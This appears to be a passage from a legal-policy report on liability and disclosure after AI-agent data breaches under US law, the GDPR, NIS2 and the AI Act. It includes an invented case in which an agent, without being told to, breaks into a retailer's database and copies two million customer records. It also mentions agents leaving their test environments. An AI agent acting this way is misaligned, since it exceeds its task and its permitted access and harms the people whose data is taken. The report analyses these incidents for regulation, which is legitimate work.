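Most past cases against individuals would apply to AI breaches only if somebody lied. Even then, an AI executive who hid an agent intrusion today might not be guilty of either of Joe Sullivan's crimes at Uber, which were obstructing a federal proceeding and concealing a felony. California's investigation of OpenAI is not federal, and an AI agent does not commit a felony. Lying to state investigators can still break state law.

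The FTC's order against Drizly's chief executive, James Cory Rellas, is a better precedent because it did not depend on a lie to investigators. The agency alleged that Rellas knew of a security incident in 2018 but hired no senior security executive before a 2020 theft of data on about 2.5 million customers. An executive who has received repeated reports of agents leaving their test environment is in a similar position. The sanction was mild, however, as Rellas paid no fine but must set up a security programme at any sizeable data business he runs over the next ten years.

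The case against Timothy Brown leaves a weaker lesson because it ended without a verdict. Still, a judge thought that a security chief could be sued personally over a public statement he knew to be false, and that reasoning could also apply to the people who write AI companies' safety claims. Insider trading law applies unchanged, so anyone who knows of an agent intrusion and sells company shares before the public learns of it risks prosecution, as happened to Jun Ying at Equifax.

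EU law has become somewhat stricter for executives of breached organisations. The NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, requires top managers to approve and oversee security measures, and requires member states to make those managers answerable for failures. None of these laws makes an executive guilty merely because an AI agent did harm.

### An invented case: two million French customers

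Suppose a German market research firm with a turnover of €200 million uses an AI agent to collect shop prices. An American developer with a turnover of €20 billion runs the agent for the firm as an online service, through an Irish subsidiary. On a Monday, without being told to, the agent enters the customer database of a French retailer with a turnover of €1 billion and copies two million records, containing names, addresses and past orders, to the German firm's storage. The German firm finds the files at 4 p.m. on Wednesday and calls the retailer, then tells the developer on Thursday.

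| Who | Must tell | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | CNIL, the French regulator | 4 p.m. on Saturday, 72 hours after the call |
| Retailer | Its customers, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| German firm | Retailer | No duty under the GDPR |
| German firm | The customers, if it is the controller of the copies | Within a month, with exceptions |
| Developer | EU AI Office, if the model and the incident meet the AI Act's tests | Following Tuesday for a serious cybersecurity breach, or 15 days for harm to fundamental rights |

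The law does not require the German firm to warn the retailer, although that would be the most useful warning. The firm is not the retailer's processor, so a processor's duty to alert its controller does not apply. If the developer had noticed the break-in first, it would arguably have had to tell the German firm, its own customer, but not the retailer. The one-month deadline comes from Article 14 of the GDPR, which requires a controller to inform people whose data it obtained from another source, but few companies would use that notice to disclose a break-in.

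Three regulators would also share the case, because the GDPR assigns a lead authority to each company rather than to each incident. France would investigate the retailer, a German state regulator the research firm, and Ireland the developer.

| Company | Maximum for security or notification failures | Maximum for breaking basic principles | Maximum under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | €20 million | €40 million | None |
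| German firm | €10 million | €20 million | None |
| Developer | €400 million | €800 million, if it is a controller | €600 million |

Past fines suggest much smaller sums. At the 0.1% to 0.3% of turnover typical of the earlier British and Irish fines, the retailer would pay €1 million to €3 million and the developer €20 million to €60 million. Compensation could cost the retailer more than the fine. If it failed to prove that its security was appropriate, and every customer won the €100 that Germany's highest civil court has suggested for loss of control over data, it would owe €200 million.

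Whether anyone would be held responsible for the copying itself depends on who counts as its controller. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a Lithuanian Covid app, that a regulator can fine a controller for what its processor does. The court made exceptions, including when the processor acts for its own purposes or in a way that the controller cannot reasonably be said to have agreed to. The German firm would argue that it agreed to a price survey, not a break-in. The developer would reply that it had no purpose of its own and wanted nothing from the retailer. If a court accepted both arguments, neither company would be the controller for the copying.

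The AEPD's approach favours holding the German firm responsible because it chose the agent and gave it the task. That seems right when the firm gave the agent broad access and did not monitor it. The approach is harsher on a firm that followed the developer's instructions but whose agent exceeded its limits anyway. In that case the developer knows far more about why the agent failed, and the Advanced fine shows that regulators can penalise a processor for its own poor safeguards.

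But suppose all three companies were careful. The retailer's defences were sound, the German firm gave the agent a narrow task and limited access, and the developer tested and monitored it properly. No regulator could fine any of them under the GDPR, because fines require negligence or intent. The ordinary hacking offence would not apply, because nobody intended the intrusion. The Product Liability Directive does not cover copied data, and the customers' claim against the retailer would fail if the retailer proved it was not responsible. Two million people would receive only a notice. French law might still give them a claim, because it makes people liable without fault for damage done by things in their custody, but lawyers dispute whether software counts as a thing.

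### Do heavy penalties discourage disclosure?

Supporters of heavy penalties argue that a company will not slow down a profitable product to avoid a fine worth 0.2% of its turnover. Opponents reply that heavy penalties lead companies to look less closely, write less down and tell nobody. This matters more with AI agents, they say, because the developer often holds the only records. Security staff raised a similar worry after Sullivan's conviction.

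A simple calculation shows when honesty pays. Call the fine for the incident *F*, the discount for reporting it *d*, the chance that a regulator finds out anyway *p*, and the extra penalty for hiding it *C*. Reporting costs *F*(1 − *d*), and hiding costs *p*(*F* + *C*) on average. A company that cares only about money reports if

*p*(*F* + *C*) > *F*(1 − *d*).

| Fine | Discount for reporting | Chance of discovery | Extra penalty needed for hiding |
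|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | None | 30% | €47 million |
| €20 million | 50% | 30% | €13 million |
| €20 million | 50% | 5% | €180 million |

A discount like the one Advanced received makes honesty much easier to enforce. But when a breach is unlikely to be discovered, even a large discount has to come with a severe penalty for silence. Australia's health portal fits the last row, since the government learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI told it. The formula leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and employees who talk, which also affect the choice to disclose.

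European fines do not yet follow this logic. Facebook quickly reported the theft of login tokens, but nearly all of its Irish fine was for the product's design. The American states came closer in their $148 million settlement with Uber, which was mainly about the company's failure to notify drivers.

One proposed answer comes from aviation, where investigators look for the cause of a crash rather than someone to blame. US law bars lawyers from using the final reports of the National Transportation Safety Board as evidence in claims for damages. The United States tried something similar for hacking in 2022 with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which judged in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. METR's visit to OpenAI is the nearest equivalent for AI, but its researchers were there with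 OpenAI's permission, while air crash investigators have legal powers to collect evidence.

Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is liable to the family of a passenger killed on an international flight, up to a fixed sum, without proof of fault. Aviation accident investigators can avoid assigning blame partly because the families do not depend on them for compensation. Breach victims have no such guarantee, so a no-blame system for AI incidents would need one, or it would protect companies and leave victims worse off.

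The other proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some consequences if it meets certain conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised security standard a defence against some data breach lawsuits. This rewards good preparation but also good paperwork, and it doesn't encourage companies to be open after a breach.

Under Germany's data protection act, a regulator may not use a company's breach notice to fine it unless the company consents, but the regulator can still use evidence it finds elsewhere. This is the better model for AI developers, provided that the protection applies only to prompt and complete reports and leaves victims free to sue. The current rule covers only notices that the GDPR requires, so in the invented case it would not protect the German firm's telephone call to the retailer.
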